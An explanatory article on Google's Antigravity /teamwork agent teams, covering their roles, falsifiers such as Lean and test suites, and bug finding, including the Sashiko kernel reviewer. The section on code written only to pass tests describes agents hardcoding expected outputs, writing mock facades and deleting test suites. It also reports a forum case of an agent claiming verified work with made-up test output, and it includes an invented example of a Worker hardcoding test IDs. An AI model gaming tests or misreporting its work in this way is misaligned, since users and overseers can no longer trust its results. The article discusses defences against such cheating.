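# Bug finding and code improvement by Google's /teamwork agent teams

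## Antigravity and its /teamwork command

Antigravity is Google's platform for writing software with AI agents. Its /teamwork command gives a single task to a team of agents, which plan, write, criticise and test for hours or days. On 13 November 2026 Vahab Mirrokni, a vice president at Google Research, reported what such teams had done in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine-learning engineering. In Google Research's announcement, *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*, he wrote that Google had done all this work with human experts and was making the tools available outside the company.

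The software results include two large translations from C++ into Rust, a newer programming language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. *Antigravity* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, identifies the translated programs as Zircon, an operating system kernel, and libgav1, a video decoder. In chemistry, according to Leiphone's *Google 又把 Agent 玩出新高度*, a Chinese account of the results, 30 agents worked out the structure of molecules from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra, which record how atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field. The agents' first-ranked answer was exactly right 95% of the time. The announcement also links to a post on the Antigravity blog about graphs with a trillion edges and about kernels for TPUs, Google's AI chips.

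The mathematical result is the most striking, but it is also the least useful for judging /teamwork. It proves the three-dimensional Hadwiger covering conjecture, which had been open for almost 70 years and says that eight slightly shrunken copies of any convex solid, each shifted into place, are always enough to cover the original. Mathematicians had previously lowered the number from 16 to 14. The new proof also exists as 13,725 lines for the proof checker Lean, with no step left unproved. But Leiphone points out that Google did not label this as a standard /teamwork run. The researchers used an experimental set-up around Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models, so a programmer who types /teamwork may not get the same set-up.

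In all of these fields, a program can reject a wrong answer. Lean rejects a faulty proof, a simulator exposes an impossible molecule, and a failing test exposes broken code. Google calls such a check a falsifier. The human experts' role is harder to determine, and it affects how much credit the teams deserve. In May 2026, Google had described a team that built a small operating system from one prompt, with no further human guidance. The November results are evidence about people and agents working together, rather than agents working alone.

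### Agents, context windows and tests

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Antigravity runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. The tools let it read and edit files, run commands in a terminal, search the web and operate a browser (Copes, 2026, *The complete guide to Google Antigravity*). The loop runs until the job is done or the user has to step in. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. The project's files stay on the user's computer, and the commands run there too. The model runs elsewhere, so Antigravity sends the prompts and the relevant code to Google's servers, or to Anthropic's if the user has picked a Claude model.

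Every model has a context window, a limit on the amount of text it can take into account at once. The request, the files the agent opens, the output of its commands and its own earlier steps all count towards the limit. Work on a bug in one file fits easily, but a job that runs for days does not. *Google Antigravity Built an OS* (Google, 2026) says that on very large tasks the windows "rapidly fill up".

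In a walkthrough that Google Cloud published, one Antigravity user saves space by writing short instruction files called skills, which he compares to a cheat sheet. They condense the documentation an agent needs, so it doesn't have to search through a large, disorganized set of documents.

Subagents also help. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for one part of the job, and it has its own context window. It might read forty files to find out why a module fails and return one paragraph, so the files never enter the first agent's window. The first agent then relies on that paragraph, and if the subagent leaves out a detail, the first agent has no indication that it is missing.

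Users can put together small teams of subagents by hand. *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app*, a blog post from 2026, describes a weekend spent on prompts for a team that would build a small application's server side, front end and some tests. Antigravity supplies ready-made subagents for browsing and research, lets users define others, and carries messages between them. /teamwork uses the same parts. According to Google, its engineers built their teams using only the subagents, background tasks and hooks (scripts that run at set points in an agent's work) that every user already had, plus many thousands of lines of instructions.

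A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with what the programmers expect. Programmers rerun the whole suite after each change to see at once whether a repair in one place has broken something elsewhere. A program can still pass every test and be wrong, because the suite checks only what somebody thought to test.

### One bug, one agent

People ordinarily use Antigravity with a single agent. The example project in Copes's guide is a page that calculates a runner's pace from a distance and a finish time. Suppose the calculator works for runs under an hour but ignores the hours in longer times. A runner who covers 10 kilometres in 1:05:00 should see a pace of 6:30 per kilometre, but the page shows 0:30.

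The user describes the problem in a sentence or two. The agent reads the project, finds the function that converts the time, and writes an implementation plan with its proposed changes. The user can step in before the agent changes any code. In a demonstration that AI Engineer, a conference organiser, summarised in 2026, the user inspects the plan, edits or comments on a particular line, and then selects "proceed". Misunderstandings are easiest to catch at this stage. If the plan were to forbid times above an hour instead of handling them properly, the user would see that in one line of text rather than discover it later in finished code.

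According to *Build with Google Antigravity* (Google, 2025), the agent fixes a bug by reproducing the problem, writing a test case, and then implementing the repair. In the example, the agent writes a test that enters 10 kilometres and 1:05:00 and expects 6:30. The test fails, which confirms and isolates the bug. The agent edits the function and runs the test again with the rest of the suite. Once everything passes, it opens the calculator in a browser, types in the numbers as a runner would, and looks at the page. If any of these checks fails, it goes back to the code and tries again.

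As it works, the agent produces documents and images for the user to review, which Google calls artifacts. They include task lists, implementation plans, screenshots, browser recordings and walkthroughs, which summarize the finished work. Google's reason for creating them was that nobody wants to scroll through a raw log of everything an agent did. A user can comment on an artifact much as on a shared document, and the agent acts on the comment without stopping. At the end, the user reviews the changed lines of code and decides whether to keep them.

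The user decides how much of this supervision takes place. For speed, the programmer who spent a weekend on four subagents let Antigravity run any terminal command and continue without asking.

Artifacts are also limited as evidence because the agent that did the work produces them. A screenshot of the correct pace for one run shows only that the page handled that run. The same agent wrote both the test and the repair, so if it had misunderstood the task (taking the pace to be per mile, say), it would probably have made the same mistake in both, and the test would have passed. The only checks in this workflow that don't come from the agent are the person reading the changes and any tests the project already had. These are usually enough for a ten-line repair, but they are much less reassuring for a hundred thousand lines.

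### Handing over a larger job

When Google released the /teamwork command in May 2026, it divided work with agents into two kinds. In synchronous work, a person corrects the agent as it goes, as in the bug fix above. In asynchronous work, which Google called "fire-and-forget", the person hands over the task and comes back for the result. Google argued that synchronous work had dominated because earlier models were not good enough to be trusted unsupervised, and that its Gemini 3.5 models had begun to change this.

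The same post gives a good reason not to rely on this too heavily. Specifications are always vague somewhere, and some problems become obvious only once part of the work exists. Without a person to settle such questions as they come up, the team has to guess, and may then build on the guess for days.

With /teamwork, the user has most influence at the start. Leiphone describes an opening phase in which the main agent and the user agree on the goal, the scope, the deliverables and the acceptance conditions. The agent writes these up as a task description, and the team begins only once the user has confirmed it. Separate agents then plan the work, write the code and look for faults in it, so no agent reviews its own code. Adding agents doesn't fix a badly chosen acceptance condition, though, because the whole team will work towards it.

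Google asked whether agent teams would lead developers to test and verify less of the code they ship, and how to avoid that, but offered no answer in May. It also conceded that users were still supervising both kinds of work through the same interface, although the two need quite different ones.

### From preview to release

Google first released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, the same day as its Gemini 3 model (Smith, 2025, *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*, Fortune). It was a free public preview for individuals on macOS, Windows and Linux, and could run Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It had a conventional code editor and a second screen, the Manager, where a user could run several agents at once in separate workspaces and watch them. Coordinating the agents was largely the user's job.

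Antigravity 2.0 followed in May 2026. It split the product into a desktop app for directing several agents, a separate editor, and a terminal version, according to Real Python's *Google Antigravity*. The Next Web's *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform* reported that Google also added a kit for building custom agents and withdrew its older terminal tool, Gemini CLI, from consumers on 18 June.

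Google released the team command with version 2.0 on 19 May as /teamwork-preview. It called the command a research preview and limited it to subscribers on its $200-a-month Ultra plan. The team ran on the subscriber's own machine, which had to stay awake while the team worked. Google later opened the command to all paid plans, according to a machine-generated summary of a post by Varun Mohan of the Antigravity team. The summary is weak evidence, but Google's later announcements don't contradict it.

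On 31 August Google (2026) announced updates to the team framework, which it had paired with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. It reported solutions to seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, with proofs checked in Lean. It also reported a processor simulator built from scratch and speed improvements to two code libraries, Eigen and ParlayHash. The libraries' maintainers had added these improvements to the official versions. This is better evidence of the quality of the teams' code than most of the other results, because people had to look at the code and agree to keep it.

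Google opened its next-generation model, Gemini 4 Argon, to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Two days later, it began to reach Antigravity users on the cheaper AI Pro plan (Schoon, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity*). The team command was still a preview when *Google quer transformar uma única instrução em uma equipe inteira de agentes* (Fraga, 2026) introduced it to Brazilian readers that same day as "Teamwork Preview".

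By 11 November Google had dropped "preview" from the command's name in its documentation. It had also added a command, described in Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board. The research announcement came two days later. Subscribers had been using /teamwork since May, and Google's *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)* was part of the documentation by 1 September, so Cornelißen is not quite right to present /teamwork and the lighter /boost as new commands. The results were new in November, as was the ability of people outside Google to run both commands with Gemini 4 models.

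### Who can use it

According to Cornelißen, anyone outside Google with suitable access to Antigravity can use /teamwork and /boost. Google did not say which subscription that requires, and its pricing page did not mention the commands. Google also opened Deep Review, a tool that checks documents, with two free runs a week. Up to 10,000 academic researchers can apply for six months of free access to the highest tier.

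Google organises its teams by patterns, which are templates that fix the agents' roles and permissions and the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. It used the Rewrite pattern, which is for translating large programs, for its two largest software results, Zircon and libgav1. In the November announcement, this pattern was only "soon to be available", with others to follow over the coming weeks. Programmers outside Google could therefore start a team that month but could not yet use the Rewrite pattern.

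## How an agent team divides the work and checks it

A /teamwork team consists of subagents with different instructions. Google published seven roles in May 2026. Only the Worker writes the program the user asked for. The others plan the work, supervise it or look for faults in it.

| Role | What it does | Limits Google stated |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Puts the user's request in order, starts the Orchestrator, supervises the job as a whole and notifies the user at the end | Writes no code, analyses no logs, makes no technical decisions |
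| Orchestrator | Splits the requirements into milestones, starts the other subagents, combines their reports | Writes no code, runs no builds |
| Explorer | Studies the requirements and earlier logs, writes a strategy for the Orchestrator | Writes no code |
| Worker | Carries out the strategy, builds the code, runs the tests | None |
| Reviewer | Checks the Worker's changes for design errors, edge cases and breaches of interface contracts | Must work independently |
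| Critic | Stress-tests the result and runs adversarial tests to find what the existing tests miss | None |
| Auditor | Investigates whether the result is genuine and robust | Must work independently |

An edge case is an unusual but possible input, such as an empty list. An interface contract specifies what one part of a program accepts from other parts and what it returns. Adversarial tests are designed to break the code.

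One reason to divide the work is that an agent easily gets overwhelmed if it has to be architect, programmer, tester and deployment lead all at once, according to Google's *Build Autonomous Developer Pipelines using agents.md and skills.md in Antigravity*, a tutorial on building such a team by hand. A better reason for the checking roles is that after an hour on a repair, a Worker's context window is full of its own arguments for why the repair is right, and a Reviewer starts without them.

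The two agents in charge can't do the work themselves. An Orchestrator that started debugging a compiler error would soon fill its context window with compiler output, leaving less room for the plan. The restriction also means that it knows the project only through other agents' reports. Google did not explain what happens when a Worker and a Reviewer disagree, but presumably the Orchestrator decides without having built or run anything itself.

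Agents with different roles can still make the same mistakes. Google strongly recommended running the preview on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the Worker, the Reviewer and the Critic would normally be the same model with different instructions. If that model is wrong about how time zones work, all three agents will probably be wrong too. A team therefore needs checks that don't depend on any model's judgment.

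### The November version

By November, Google had built the roles into patterns, its templates for organising a team. According to Leiphone, the framework chooses a pattern to suit the task. Long Proof is for mathematics, Distributed Coding is for engineering work across many files, and Iterative Coding is for tightly coupled code, where every change affects the next one. There is also a Rewrite pattern. Each pattern sets out how the team backtracks if something fails.

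Google had also added a Challenger role, which looks for counterexamples and defects in edge cases. A counterexample is a single case in which a general claim fails. If a Worker reports that its function sorts any list, one list that comes out in the wrong order disproves that claim. A Challenger's findings are easier to act on than a Critic's because another agent can run the counterexample and see the failure, whereas somebody has to judge whether a criticism of the design is fair.

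The proof of the Hadwiger covering conjecture includes a good example of a case a Challenger should look for. Part of the argument works only if a certain curve on the solid's surface is shorter than 12 units. Averaging over all viewing directions gives a length of at most 12. The average can equal 12 only for parallelepipeds (slanted boxes), so the proof handles them separately by directly constructing eight copies that cover them. A proof that omitted this case would be wrong, even though the argument works for every other solid.

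Leiphone's list of the November roles has no Reviewer. The Critic on that list examines both the reasoning and the implementation, so Google may have merged the Reviewer and Critic roles and passed much of the stress-testing to the Challenger. The Auditor now checks the records of what the agents ran. Another role, the Success Auditor, tests the finished product end to end before the team hands it over.

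Leiphone also describes three verification modes. Development mode lets agents reuse existing code as usual, Demo mode limits how much of the core logic they can take from outside, and Benchmark mode requires an independent implementation and checks it strictly. Whether reuse is acceptable depends on the project's purpose. Using a well-tested payment library is sensible when building a shop website, but copying an existing operating system is cheating when the goal is to test whether the team can write one. In an early run in May, the agents did draw on conversations left over from previous attempts.

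### What each falsifier rejects

Cornelißen describes several agents trying out solutions in parallel, while falsifiers determine which ones work. He lists four kinds of falsifier: test suites, simulators, the proof checker Lean 4 and hardware counters for measuring performance. With any of these, if the check is sound, one failure is enough to reject a result, but a pass means only that this check found nothing wrong.

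A test suite catches faults on the inputs it covers but misses faults on any other input. A failing test usually gives the programmer a good idea of where to look. A suite that people wrote for an older version of the program is especially useful, because they weren't trying to make the agents' code pass.

Even with a very large test suite, people still have to decide which changes to ship. Google's Python kit for building agents has about 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 unit tests, each checking one small piece of the program. Gemini 4 Argon spent 11 hours overnight looking for ways to make the kit faster. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) reported in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* that the engineers shipped two of the optimisations and rejected four in review.

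Simulators can reject a design that contradicts a model of how the real thing behaves. Ibex's *Co-simulation System*, part of the documentation for a processor core, describes a particularly strict version of this check. A reference simulator runs in lockstep with the processor design, and the system compares every instruction and memory access, so an error shows up at the instruction that caused it rather than much later as an unexplained crash. The system also forwards events such as interrupts and memory errors to the reference simulator. Without this, the two would behave differently even when the design was correct, and the check would reject it.

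The errors a simulator misses depend on how good its model is. It can't detect a mistake that the reference and the design share, or a fault in an instruction that no test program uses. In the chemistry work, the agents had a simulator of the physical constraints, but their first-ranked structure was still wrong 5% of the time. Sometimes the simulator itself needs testing. When a team built a processor simulator, Google compared it with real hardware and found a 0.71% error in its cycle timing.

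Lean 4 is the strictest of the four. It checks each step of a formal proof and rejects the whole proof if one step doesn't follow. This helps with proofs as long as the ones Google's teams produced for Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, which run to more than 40 pages, because people don't have to search for a faulty step themselves.

But Lean only checks the proof of the statement it is given, which may not be the statement somebody meant. *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research* (2026) makes this point about both mathematics and software. An agent could state a program's requirement as "if false, then true", which holds for every program, and Lean would accept the proof, so somebody who understands the problem still has to read the statement.

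The same gap appears when programmers use Lean to verify ordinary code. Rust lets programmers mark code as unsafe and do things there that the compiler can't check. According to Lean (2026), such code accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem, and programmers use only prose comments to document the rules that keep it safe. A team at Google is building Anneal, a tool that lets programmers write these rules as Lean specifications next to the code. The team designed it for AI agents, and Antigravity has written unsafe Rust and proved it sound. For some opaque operations, though, the programmer writes down what must hold before and after, and Lean takes this as an axiom. If the axiom is wrong, the code can still corrupt memory even though Lean accepts the proof.

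Hardware performance counters are small registers inside a processor that count events such as clock cycles and failed attempts to find data in fast memory. A team can use them to check whether a change made a program faster, rather than rely on an agent's explanation of why it should have. The result is for a particular machine and input, and may differ on another processor. The counters also don't measure whether the program works, and a function that returns immediately without doing anything would appear fast. A team that is optimising code therefore also needs a test suite to catch changes that break the program.

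### Code written only to pass the tests

An agent told to make the tests pass can follow that instruction literally. Google warned in May that a language model may do this when a task is too hard. It may hardcode a test's expected output, writing a function that returns 42 because the test checks for 42. Or it may write a mock facade, a module with all the right function names but no real implementation. A facade for a database, for instance, might answer every query from a short fixed list that contains the records used in the tests.

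Agents can also undermine the tests. *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research* warns of tests that assert only that true is true, and of agents that quietly delete the test suite so that the automatic checks report no failures. Both look like success in a summary of the project.

In May 2026, a single Antigravity agent reported work it hadn't done, according to *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's report on Google's developer forum. The agent displayed changes to several files. After the user clicked "Accept all", it said it had implemented and verified the work, and it included output from passing tests. When the user checked the disk, none of the new files existed and the relevant old ones were unchanged. The agent later explained that it had entered a "simulated success loop", in which it treated a shadow copy of the file system as the real one and made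 up the test output. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the missing files are better evidence, even if they come from one user. A Reviewer reading the displayed changes might have found nothing wrong with them.

Part of the remedy is to stop agents from changing the tests. Cornelißen recommends making test files read-only, or at least having reviewers check any change to them separately. According to Leiphone, a Worker can't meet the acceptance conditions by altering tests or leaving an empty implementation.

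Hidden tests are another option. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, by simonw, explains that StrongDM's agents write both the code and the tests, so the company often keeps scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do, outside the codebase. An agent that can't see a scenario can't write code that works only for that scenario. However, a language model judges whether the software satisfies the scenarios, so this check is less rigid than a test suite and can be wrong in less predictable ways.

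In Google's teams, catching fakes is mainly the Auditor's job. The May version used static analysis, which examines code without running it. It checked for cheating separately from correctness, because test results don't show whether an attempt was honest. Static analysis is good at finding a bare constant where a calculation should be, but worse at finding one that the Worker has wrapped in a pointless calculation. It also can't show that a test was run, so the November Auditor's check of the execution records is an improvement. In the forum user's case, a record made by the system rather than the agent would have exposed the problem immediately.

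### Why each agent sees only part of the project

In the November version, each agent gets only the files and tools it needs for its part of the task. Cornelißen reports that this is meant to keep the context from drifting on jobs that last several days. Old file versions and dropped plans can still influence an agent that has them in its context window, so it may keep following a plan that the team has abandoned.

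For the same reason, according to Leiphone, agents pass each other a structured account of the project instead of their whole chat history. The account covers the project's goals, plan, progress, dependencies and verification records. It stays in files in the workspace, where the next agent can read the parts it needs.

Restricting access also limits the damage an agent can do. Explorers have read-only access in the November version, so they can't change the code they are investigating. A Worker without permission to edit the tests has to fix the program to make them pass.

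An agent with narrow access may not see a file that matters. Leiphone gives the example of a change to one module's interface, which can affect several components that depend on it. A Worker that sees only its own module can break those components without noticing. The Orchestrator therefore has to keep an accurate record of dependencies, and somebody has to test the parts together. If the record omits a dependency, narrow access makes the mistake harder to discover.

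### Keeping a long run going

Workers and Explorers come and go, but the Orchestrator lasts for the whole job and receives a report from every subagent it starts. Its context window would eventually fill up. Google's solution in May was for the Orchestrator to replace itself:

1. The Orchestrator counts the subagents it has started.
2. When the count reaches a limit, it writes the complete state of the project to handoff files.
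3. It stops its own background tasks.
4. It starts a successor with the same goals and permissions.
5. The successor reads the files and carries on, and the old Orchestrator shuts down.

Google did not publish the limit. The number of subagents is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to how full the context window is, because one report may be a paragraph long and another several pages. The quality of the handover depends on the files. If the Orchestrator found that a library was unreliable and didn't write it down, its successor will have to discover this again.

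Saving reports to disk also protects the work from crashes. In *Incident report*, another Antigravity user described an agent that kept its findings in memory instead of saving them in reports or delegating to its assigned subagents. It lost the work when the program shut down abruptly.

In *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, a forum thread, a user complained about runs that generate 30 to 50 or more of these files in Markdown, a format for lightly marked-up text. The user estimated that in every cycle the formatting alone wasted tens of thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for usage. A more compact format might well save money, but it would be harder for people to read, and they may need to read the files when a run goes wrong.

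A subagent may also get stuck in an infinite loop, hang while compiling, or wait for data that never arrives, and the rest of the team may then wait for it. To prevent this, the subagents record their progress in files, and a scheduled task regularly checks the timestamps. If a file has gone too long without an update, the Sentinel stops the subagent and restarts it. This check is crude, because a long compilation may look like a hang, and an agent that keeps trying the same bad idea will pass as long as it updates its file.

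Sometimes the whole team stops because the user's quota or credits have run out. Google warned that a complex task might use up a week's quota on its most expensive plan before finishing. The user can buy more credits and tell the team to continue, and it resumes where it left off.

When the Orchestrator concludes that the team has reached every milestone, the system forces a final audit before the Sentinel notifies the user. Requiring a check here is sensible because the Orchestrator has relied on reports throughout and may be mistaken. In the November version, the Success Auditor's end-to-end test serves a similar purpose.

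### An invented example

In an invented example, an online shop has a function that calculates a product's average star rating. It removes reviews marked as spam, then adds up the remaining stars and divides by the number of reviews left.

```python
def average_rating(reviews):
    stars = [r.stars for r in reviews if not r.is_spam]
    return sum(stars) / len(stars)
```

The function crashes for a new product because it divides by zero when there are no reviews. The Orchestrator sends an Explorer to investigate. The Explorer reads the error log and the function, finds the division, and writes a short strategy for handling an empty list before dividing. The Explorer doesn't specify what the function should return.

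The Worker makes the function return 0 when the list is empty. It adds a test that calls the function with an empty list and checks that nothing crashes. The whole test suite passes.

**The Reviewer catches the wrong fix.** It compares the change with the function's documentation, which specifies that a product without ratings should get `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. The product page displays "No reviews yet" when it receives `None`. The Worker's version would show every new product with zero stars, as if customers had rated it badly. The Worker changes the result to `None` and tightens the test to require it.

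This version satisfies the Reviewer, so the Critic tries to break it. It invents a product with two reviews, numbered 101 and 102, and marks both as spam. The list isn't empty when the function receives it, but nothing remains after the spam filter, and the function divides by zero again. The Critic adds this case to the tests. (In the November version, a Challenger might find it.)

Now suppose that the Worker takes a shortcut:

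```python
if not reviews or [r.id for r in reviews] == [101, 102]:
    return None
```

Every test passes, including the Critic's. The function still crashes for any other product whose reviews are all spam.

**The Auditor catches the hardcoded answer.** Its static analysis finds the review numbers 101 and 102 in both the function and the test. A rating calculation should not depend on either number, and they come only from the test. The Auditor has to accept `None`, which is also a fixed answer, because the documentation calls for it whenever there is nothing to average. A Reviewer would probably also notice the trick in a function this short, but it would be much easier to miss among thousands of changed lines.

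The Worker finally moves the check to after the spam filter:

```python
def average_rating(reviews):
    stars = [r.stars for r in reviews if not r.is_spam]
    if not stars:
        return None
    return sum(stars) / len(stars)
```

This handles an empty list and a list containing only spam for the same reason, without special cases. The Reviewer and the Critic look at it again, the final audit finds nothing suspicious, and the Sentinel tells the user the job is done.

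An error in the documentation could still have got past all of them. If another programmer had changed the product page so that it no longer accepted `None`, the Reviewer would have insisted on a value that broke the page. The Success Auditor might have caught this if its end-to-end test had opened the page of a product with no reviews.

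## Finding bugs in existing code

In the shop example, a crash had already shown that the rating function was faulty. Often agents have no crash or failing test to start from. A program that people have used for years may pass its whole test suite and still contain a hundred errors that nobody has noticed. Agents also have to decide whether an odd-looking line is an error or a deliberate workaround, and the programmer who knew may have left long ago.

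There is almost no public evidence of how well /teamwork finds bugs in existing code. Neither the August results that Google listed nor the November results that Cornelißen and Leiphone describe include a case in which a team searched existing code and found a bug. There is therefore no data on what kinds of bugs the teams find, how many they find, how they confirm or repair them, or how often they raise false alarms.

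The two translations into Rust come closest to finding bugs in existing code, but translating a program is a poor way to look for errors in it. If the original video decoder outputs a wrong pixel, a bit-exact copy must output the same wrong pixel. Rust's compiler may force the agents to remove some memory errors, but that doesn't produce a list of the errors in the C++.

A /teamwork team has a Critic, a Challenger and an Auditor to look for errors. In the reported projects, they checked the team's own new work against acceptance conditions. They may not be as successful with old code that has no written requirements.

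Google's documentation suggests the lighter /boost command for "tricky bugs". Its listed uses include race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first, and investigations into the root cause of a failure, which start from a known problem. The documentation gives no measured results for these uses.

Google has documented two other ways of using agents to find bugs that don't use /teamwork. In a tutorial, Antigravity agents audit a web shop. A system called Sashiko reviews changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

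### Precision and recall

A bug finder can fail by reporting bugs that don't exist or by missing real ones. Precision is the share of its reports that are real bugs, and recall is the share of the code's bugs that it reports.

Suppose a program contains 100 bugs, and agents report 50 suspected bugs, of which 30 are real. Precision is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and recall is 30 out of 100, or 30%.

Now suppose other agents check the 50 reports before anyone else sees them. They reject 18 of the 20 false reports but also 3 of the 30 real ones.

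| | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs reported | 30 | 27 |
| False reports | 20 | 2 |
| Precision | 60% | 93% |
| Recall | 30% | 27% |

If a programmer needs half an hour to look into each report, the original list takes 25 hours, 10 of them spent on bugs that don't exist. The checked list takes 14.5 hours, with one hour spent on false reports. Checking the list is usually worth it, but not if one of the three real bugs it removed lets an attacker take over the machine, because the programmer will never see that report.

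Precision and recall are not very informative on their own. A tool could achieve perfect recall by flagging every line, which would make it useless, or perfect precision by reporting a single obvious bug and missing any others.

Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. People can estimate precision by checking a sample of the tool's reports, but to calculate recall they need to know which bugs the tool missed. They can test it on known bugs, either by planting errors in a program or by using an old version with bugs that people have since found.

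### Auditing a web shop with parallel agents

Google's tutorial *Build a Multi-Language Code Auditor with Parallel Antigravity Agents* uses Antigravity's ordinary subagents, and the user directs every step with a separate prompt. The agents audit Online Boutique, a demonstration shop made up of many small services in several programming languages.

A coordinator agent first lists the services and the language each is written in. The user picks the languages to work on, and one subagent per language runs the existing unit tests. It makes sense to run them before changing any code, because the user might otherwise blame a later repair for a test that was already failing.

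The coordinator then writes an audit plan and stops. The plan covers code quality, exception handling (what a service does when an operation fails) and the formatting of database queries. The user can then add comments, and Google's example is a request to make sure that all public methods are well documented. An undocumented method may work perfectly, so the audit's findings can include more than bugs. Anyone measuring the precision of such an audit would first have to decide whether missing documentation counts as a real finding.

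Once the user approves the plan, the subagents scan their own folders in parallel, and the coordinator merges their findings into one report, sorted by language and then by priority. Each finding includes the file, the lines, a code snippet and an explanation of the problem, so readers can go straight to the code and dismiss false positives more quickly.

Splitting the work by language keeps the subagents out of each other's files but, like narrow access in a /teamwork team, it can hide errors in how the parts work together. For example, if one service sends a price in cents and another, written in a different language, reads it as dollars, each service looks correct on its own.

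For the repairs, Google describes three approaches:

- One agent per language fixes everything at once. This may produce more changes than the user can follow.
- A single agent works through all the issues in one language, which is easier to manage but still requires trust in changes across many files.
- An agent fixes one issue, and the user inspects the result before it starts the next.

The tutorial takes the third approach. The agent fixes the top finding in the user's chosen language and shows the changed code. A subagent then reruns the unit tests for that language. If they pass, the audit agent rechecks the code and marks the issue as resolved unless it still finds the problem.

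This procedure is good at catching repairs that break something else, but it can't detect false findings. Suppose the audit agent flags code that was correct. Another agent rewrites it harmlessly, the old tests still pass, and the audit agent no longer finds the problem it reported. The report then lists the issue as resolved, although there was never a bug.

A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code would be much better evidence. Google mentions adding a unit test only as an optional step after the repair. Antigravity's usual procedure for a single bug is stricter, because the agent writes the test first and confirms that it fails.

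The tutorial demonstrates a procedure but doesn't measure how well it works. Nobody knows how many faults Online Boutique contains, so the audit's recall cannot be calculated. The user also does much of the checking by approving the plan, granting the subagents permission to run their tools, reading the report and inspecting the first repair. Google suggests giving the agents more freedom with the remaining repairs.

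### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Linux developers send proposed kernel changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where other developers review them. On 17 March 2026 a Google engineer announced Sashiko, a system that does some of this reviewing automatically. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) wrote that it was already reviewing every patch sent to the main kernel list and several others. It used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, and Google provided the computing power. The project now belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and other open-source software.

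Sashiko came out two months before /teamwork and doesn't depend on any outside coding agent. It reviews one change at a time instead of auditing a whole program, using whatever surrounding code and history it needs. It is meant to catch bugs before they enter the kernel. Developers can also run it on changes already committed to a local copy.

The Linux Foundation's documentation, *sashiko 0.2.5*, lists eleven stages. In each of the first seven, the model checks the patch for a different kind of mistake.

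| Stage | What it examines | Errors it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Main goal | The idea behind the change | Design flaws, changes that break existing programs |
| 2. Implementation | Whether the code matches its description | Missing pieces, undocumented side effects |
| 3. Execution flow | The path through the C code | Logic errors, unhandled failures, counts that are off by one |
| 4. Resources | Memory and other objects, from creation to release | Memory that the kernel never releases, releases twice or uses after release |
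| 5. Locking | Code that runs at the same time | Deadlocks, in which two operations wait for each other forever |
| 6. Security | Openings for an attacker | Access outside a block of memory, leaks of its old contents |
| 7. Hardware | Code that controls devices | Wrong register accesses, faulty data transfers |

/teamwork's roles divide the work by activity, such as planning, writing or criticising, while Sashiko's stages divide it by type of error. Dividing by type of error helps a reviewer because a model that has to look for everything at once may stop after finding a logic error and never check which code frees the memory.

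Seven readings can produce seven sets of false alarms, so the next three stages cut down the list of concerns. Stage 8 merges duplicates. Stage 9 compares the concerns that earlier stages raised with the ones they dismissed, and rechecks the code where the two conflict.

In a hypothetical case, the resources stage reports that a driver frees memory while a timer may still be using it. The locking stage has dismissed the same concern because the driver stops the timer first. Stage 9 has to check whether the driver always stops the timer. If so, stage 9 drops the concern. But if the driver skips that step when the device fails to start, the concern stands and the locking stage was wrong.

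Stage 10 rechecks the remaining concerns, removes false ones and estimates how serious each one is. Stage 11 turns the result into a polite email with comments next to the relevant lines, in the format kernel developers already use.

None of Sashiko's eleven stages runs the patched kernel, so it has no falsifier in Google's sense. Sashiko relies on a model's judgment to remove false alarms, and a plausible mistake can survive every stage. A counterexample from a /teamwork Challenger would be better evidence, but counterexamples are often hard to run on kernel code because many errors appear only with a particular device attached or when two operations happen at the same time.

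### Sashiko's detection and false-alarm rates

According to the Linux Foundation, Sashiko found 53.6% of a set of known bugs in a test with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The set came from the 1,000 most recent changes tagged as bug fixes in the official kernel. By convention, the tag identifies the earlier change that introduced the bug, so the testers knew which changes were faulty and what was wrong with each.

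This is a good design because the testers did not filter the list, so they could not leave out the hard cases. Using recent fixes also makes it less likely that the model had seen the answers in its training data. The score still depends on how strictly the testers matched Sashiko's comments to the known bugs. A comment that the locking looks suspicious is much less useful than one that identifies the two operations that can block each other.

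The documentation adds that this is "in some sense" already better than human reviewers, because all of these bugs had got past them. That comparison is unfair to the reviewers, who score zero by construction because the test contains only bugs they missed. If they had stopped 3,000 other bugs before those 1,000 got through, they would have caught 75% of the total, and nobody knows how many of the 3,000 Sashiko would have found. The test is much better evidence that Sashiko is a useful addition to human review, since it caught more than half of the bugs that people had missed.

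Its recall for all kernel bugs is probably lower than 53.6%, because the test includes only bugs that somebody eventually found and fixed. The kernel presumably contains others that are harder for both people and models to notice.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Based on limited manual checks, the documentation puts the rate "well within 20% range" and describes most of these cases as a grey zone. For example, a report might warn that the code doesn't check for a condition that can't occur now but could after a later change. Developers could disagree about whether that is a false alarm or a reason to add the check.

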